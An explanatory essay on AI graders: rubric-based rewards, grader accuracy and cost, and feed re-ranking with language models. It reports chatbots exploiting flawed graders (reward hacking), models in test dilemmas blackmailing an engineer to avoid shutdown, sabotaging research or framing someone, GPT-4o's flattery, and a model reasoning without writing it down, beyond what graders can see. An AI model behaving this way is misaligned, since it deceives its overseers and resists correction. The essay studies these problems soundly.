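Judging a chatbot's advice about a marriage requires reading it, and paying people to read has always been expensive. Cunningham and colleagues explain that platforms have scored the quality of posts by paying people to rate them, training software on those ratings, or writing fixed rules. A language model can instead read a post or a reply and apply a criterion written in plain English, such as "gives a reason for its advice".

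### From a written principle to a reward

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a way of training on an AI model's judgements, in 2022. A chatbot writes two replies to the same prompt, and a second model picks the one that better follows a set of written principles. Those picks train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning (TDWI, 2026). The second model replaces the paid rater, but the lab keeps most of the older procedure.

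Anthropic's current constitution, released in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave and explains why. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that the company uses the document to produce example conversations and to rank replies. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its similar document, the Model Spec, as its "formal framework for model behavior". Neither company claims that its models follow its document perfectly. OpenAI regards the Model Spec as partly a description of its models' behavior and partly a target for training and testing, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

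A principle such as "be honest" doesn't specify what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Labs therefore also use rubrics, written lists of criteria, often with a separate list for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. A model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is

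$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader decides the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. A reply gets credit for meeting criteria with positive weights and avoiding those with negative weights, and its score is that credit as a share of the total.

Suppose a user with a cold asks whether to take antibiotics left over from last year. One reply praises the user for acting early and calls the tablets a sensible precaution. The other says bluntly that antibiotics don't work on colds. Both recommend rest and explain when to see a doctor.

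| Criterion | Weight | Pleasing reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics don't work on colds | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ways to ease the symptoms | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathises with the user | 1 | Yes | No |
| Encourages the user to take the tablets | −4 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.40** | **0.93** |

The pleasing reply earns 6 of 15 points and the blunt one earns 14. Users with a thumbs-up button might have favoured the pleasing reply, but whoever wrote the rubric knew which fact mattered most.

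A careless grader might credit the pleasing reply with the first criterion because it mentions both antibiotics and colds. Its reward would rise to 0.73, still lower than the blunt reply's. But if the author had also forgotten the last criterion, the pleasing reply would score 1.00 and the blunt one 0.91, so training would teach the chatbot to recommend the tablets.

### What AI grading costs and how accurate it is

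In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on 12,519 medical questions, going through the set five times. The rubrics they analysed had about 26 criteria each. If the chatbot wrote eight replies to a question each time, the grader would have to make about 13 million decisions. A person who took ten seconds over each would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work.

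Labs rarely publish what one judgement costs them, so the prices here are invented to show the scale. Paying a person $30 an hour to check one reply against 26 criteria would cost about $2.17. Using a model that processes 3,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per check, at $0.50 per million tokens, would cost $0.0015. Grading 500,000 replies would therefore cost about $750 with the model and $1.1 million with people. The model would still be far cheaper if its price were fifty times higher.

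Mahmoud and colleagues also checked how well leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) agreed with medical and scientific experts on whether replies met particular criteria. The models scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, where 100 means perfect agreement. Human experts agree with one another about as well.

The researchers then used the three models as a reference panel to test cheaper graders. These are the results for medical questions:

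| Grader | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly said "met" | Wrongly said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Almost all of the weakest grader's mistakes were too generous. These mistakes are especially harmful in training, because rewarding the chatbot for a fault makes it more likely to repeat it. GPT-OSS-120B costs considerably more to run than GPT-4o-mini, so labs still have to trade accuracy against price.

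Rubrics can make cheap AI graders more useful. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training on rubrics with training on a single overall score from an AI grader. Their best rubric method did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics also helped smaller graders match people's preferences more closely.

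HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, so training a chatbot on rubrics prepares it for that kind of test. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the chatbot became more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, because those questions have fixed answers.

Rubrics can also improve training where an answer key exists, since a key can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes one project that used automatic checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Using both worked better than using either alone.

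### Higher scores and worse replies

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot trains against a flawed grader. They used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in some training runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, they asked the reference panel to check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met.

With the weaker grader, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new successes early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, it unanimously rejected between 15% and 21% throughout. On HealthBench, the chatbot with the weaker grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the chatbot with the stronger grader kept improving.

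The graders often gave a reply credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim it only implied. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds.

The rubric itself caused another problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained chatbot's replies on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original chatbot's replies on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

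About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. The chatbot learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this kind of result, since optimising a proxy comes at the expense of whatever the proxy leaves out. An expert can list the facts a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead.

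These experiments used fairly small chatbots and one training run per set-up, and AI models also made the overall judgements. The researchers didn't test the obvious remedy of giving more weight to faults. Still, the results are a strong reason not to judge a chatbot by the rubric used to train it.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a simple way to tell when training has stopped helping. They have the chatbot write replies with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In their experiments, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The check can detect a chatbot exploiting its grader, but not a fault in the rubric, because the replies used as the standard are written with that rubric.

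A lab can also use several graders at once. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that makes disagreement between AI graders part of the reward. Earlier researchers found that a panel of small models could evaluate replies better than one large model, with less bias towards any one model's style. But a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make, and the weak and strong graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments made the same kinds of mistakes.

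### Training on the reasons behind a principle

Written principles can also shape a chatbot through examples, without using a grader's score as the reward. Anthropic used this approach after finding that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training examples by measuring how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

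| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice examples, the model only talked to a person who had a decision to make, while in the tests it could take actions itself. The examples still worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and they improved the model's results more on a broader set of safety tests.

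Training on cases like the tests carried over less well to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

The constitution mattered most in the final step of producing the advice examples, when Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of the document. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. When the researchers selected examples with the older signal, Anthropic's existing preference model, the results were worse than when an AI grader only checked them for good behaviour.

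Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They say labs also need rewards that are consistent with the constitution, so the problem of grading remains.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because one kind of training can generalize better than another and still fail in many situations. But Lindsey's remark is a reason not to treat good results on a few fictional dilemmas as proof that a model has adopted the constitution.

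Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A grader that reads a model's reasoning can judge only the part the model writes down.

### Re-ranking feeds with language models

Platforms could use language models to label posts, as labs use them to grade replies. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X with a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. A language model looked for eight attitudes in political posts, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Its accuracy was about the same as the level of agreement among trained people. The whole process added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed.

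In an experiment with 727 people, an extension moved such posts down the feed for some of them. After a week, they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those with the normal feed. In a separate experiment, adding such posts made people feel 2.5 degrees colder.

Neither change had a statistically significant effect on engagement, but the experiments were too small to settle the question for a company. People shown fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for the control group. That 2.6% difference could easily be due to chance, but a real fall of that size would worry executives who track daily use.

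*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which grew out of a competition of the same name for researchers to design better feeds. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, each person had either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. All five used language models to find posts to promote or add, such as posts that both Democrats and Republicans would probably find valuable.

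| Outcome | Average effect of the five alternatives |
|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| How good people's experiences on the platforms were | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No measurable effect |

The fall in time on Facebook would be expected if Facebook had already tuned its feed to maximise use. The rise on X is more surprising. If the rise is real, X could have reduced hostility between its users and gained some of their time, so the incentive explanation can't account for why it kept the old ranking. But the extension worked only on computers, so some of the extra time may have replaced time on phones.

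Users' experiences got worse mainly with two of the five alternatives, one adding news and the other adding posts that challenged political stereotypes. A third, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without measurably worsening users' experiences. That makes it the most promising of the five. The experiment can't rule out a small effect on well-being, since even the average effect on polarisation was only just large enough to detect.

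A platform could also let users decide how the labels affect ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and novelty. Users said how much they wanted to see of each, and the system reordered their X feeds to match. Any two posts were in the same order in the new and original feeds only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

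In blind comparisons, people could tell which feed reflected the values they had chosen, though this became harder as they combined more values. The result is stronger evidence that the labels captured those values than that the feed benefited people, since people can recognise a feed without benefiting from it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also found a large gap between ranking by stated preferences and ranking by engagement. When young adults arranged news posts by what they said they wanted, their feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did.

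The labels still depend on technical choices that users never see. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that filtered videos according to what people said they wanted to see more of or avoid. The system removed the videos it classed as unwanted, but the researchers still found some in people's feeds when they measured later, because they used a less precise cut-off for measuring than for filtering.

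### Who chooses the principles, and what the grader answers to

An AI grader makes a principle easier to apply, but someone still has to choose the principle. Stray and colleagues treated less hostility between parties as an improvement, although users' experiences became slightly worse. A platform that adopted their ranking would be putting a benefit to society ahead of some users' enjoyment. That may be the right decision, but using a language model to carry it out doesn't make it neutral. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research showing that models' outputs tend to favour Western and left-leaning values.

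AI labs face the same question, and they write their own principles. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that Claude's constitution is a tool for training a model and can mislead people who read it as a system of governance. Publishing the principles lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the company's stated aims, which they can't do with secret ranking weights, but it doesn't give them any power over those aims.

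An older signal can also outweigh a written principle. OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but users' approval outweighed it in the update that made GPT-4o flattering. OpenAI later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models met them.

OpenAI has since described how it checks the rubrics it uses for such tests. People label example replies as following or breaking the Model Spec, and the company compares their labels with the grades produced with each rubric. When the two disagree, reviewers look for a mistake in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it or the human label. This keeps the grader's decisions consistent with the written principle, as far as people can recognise when a reply follows it.

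A company could instead choose its grader by how well the scores predict users' behaviour. Suppose it tests two sets of instructions for grading "lasting benefit". Grades from the first match experts' grades 80% of the time but barely predict which users will come back next week. Grades from the second match only 65% of the time but predict return visits well. If the company chooses the second because it measures success by retention, it has built a retention model and labelled the output "lasting benefit". Training on those grades would bring back the old proxy, and the written criteria would make this harder to notice.

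A better check would be to ask users months later whether the advice had helped them. An AI grader can't shorten that wait, because it is given only the reply and not what the user did with it. But checking a grader takes far fewer answers than measuring the effect of a product change on well-being. About 800 answers would give a company an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between the grades and users' later answers. The correlation wouldn't prove that better replies caused the benefit, since people with easier problems might get better replies and also be happier later. Still, almost any company with a popular chatbot could afford to collect 800 answers, so cost is a poor reason to check a grader against return visits instead.
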